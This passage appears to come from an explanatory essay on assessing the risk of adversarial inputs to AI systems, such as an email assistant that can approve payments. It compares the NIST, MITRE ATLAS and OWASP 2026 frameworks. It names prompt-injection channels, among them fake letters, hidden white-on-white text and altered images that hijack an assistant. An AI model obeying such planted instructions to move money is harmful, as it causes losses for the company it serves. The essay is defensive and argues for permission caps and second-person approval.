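Suppose the email assistant can also approve payments, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an attacker uses it to steal $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, the same as for the plausible messages. But the company can afford to lose $10,000 every year, while a single loss of $10 million might bankrupt it.

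The probability of a rare event is also hard to estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, but the company would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. It could learn little from a clean record about which estimate was right.

The company should therefore decide which single losses it cannot accept and make sure that a deceived model can't cause them. For these losses, the worst-case argument is persuasive even if perturbations are rare. The company could cap the payments the assistant can approve, or require a second person to approve large ones through a separate system. These limits work against every kind of input, so the company doesn't need to know which kind is more likely.

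How much risk is acceptable depends on the organisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explicitly makes no recommendation on this.

### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP cover

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. They have no separate category for inputs that people would accept as ordinary. Their chapter on misleading deployed predictive models deals mostly with computed perturbations, but they describe black-box attacks as the most practical and say researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test the worst case.

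The real cases in that chapter are much cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including some that used masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Prosecutors later said a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A company that set its priorities by the number of pages the guide gives each method would give perturbations too much weight.

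MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite several of its cases, including ways around malware detectors and an email filter, but note that these were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to real attacks. A company therefore can't use the number of ATLAS cases to estimate how often criminals use a method.

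In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection came first again, although incident numbers alone would not have put it on the list. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and data from 7,714 incidents for the other 25%.

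OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent prompt injection. This is plausible, but incident numbers would also be low if practitioners overestimated the threat. The ranking is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate needed for a loss estimate.

The list also groups attacks that require different defences. In a summary by the software company Respan, prompt injection includes input that people can't read or see, and it can arrive as text, an image or sound. The fake auditors' letter, white text on a white page and a photograph altered to hijack an assistant would all count as prompt injection.

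The broad category works well for OWASP's main advice, which is to assume that attackers will eventually get the model to follow their instructions and to limit what the model can do and access. OWASP also moved "excessive agency", which includes giving a model more permissions than it needs, from sixth place to third. But the broad category is not specific enough for choosing a filter or deciding what reviewers should look at.

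OWASP (2026) has expanded the links between its list and the NIST and MITRE frameworks, which should make an attack easier to look up in all three. A company still has to add two facts about its own system: who sees each input before the model acts on it, and whether an attacker can download the model.
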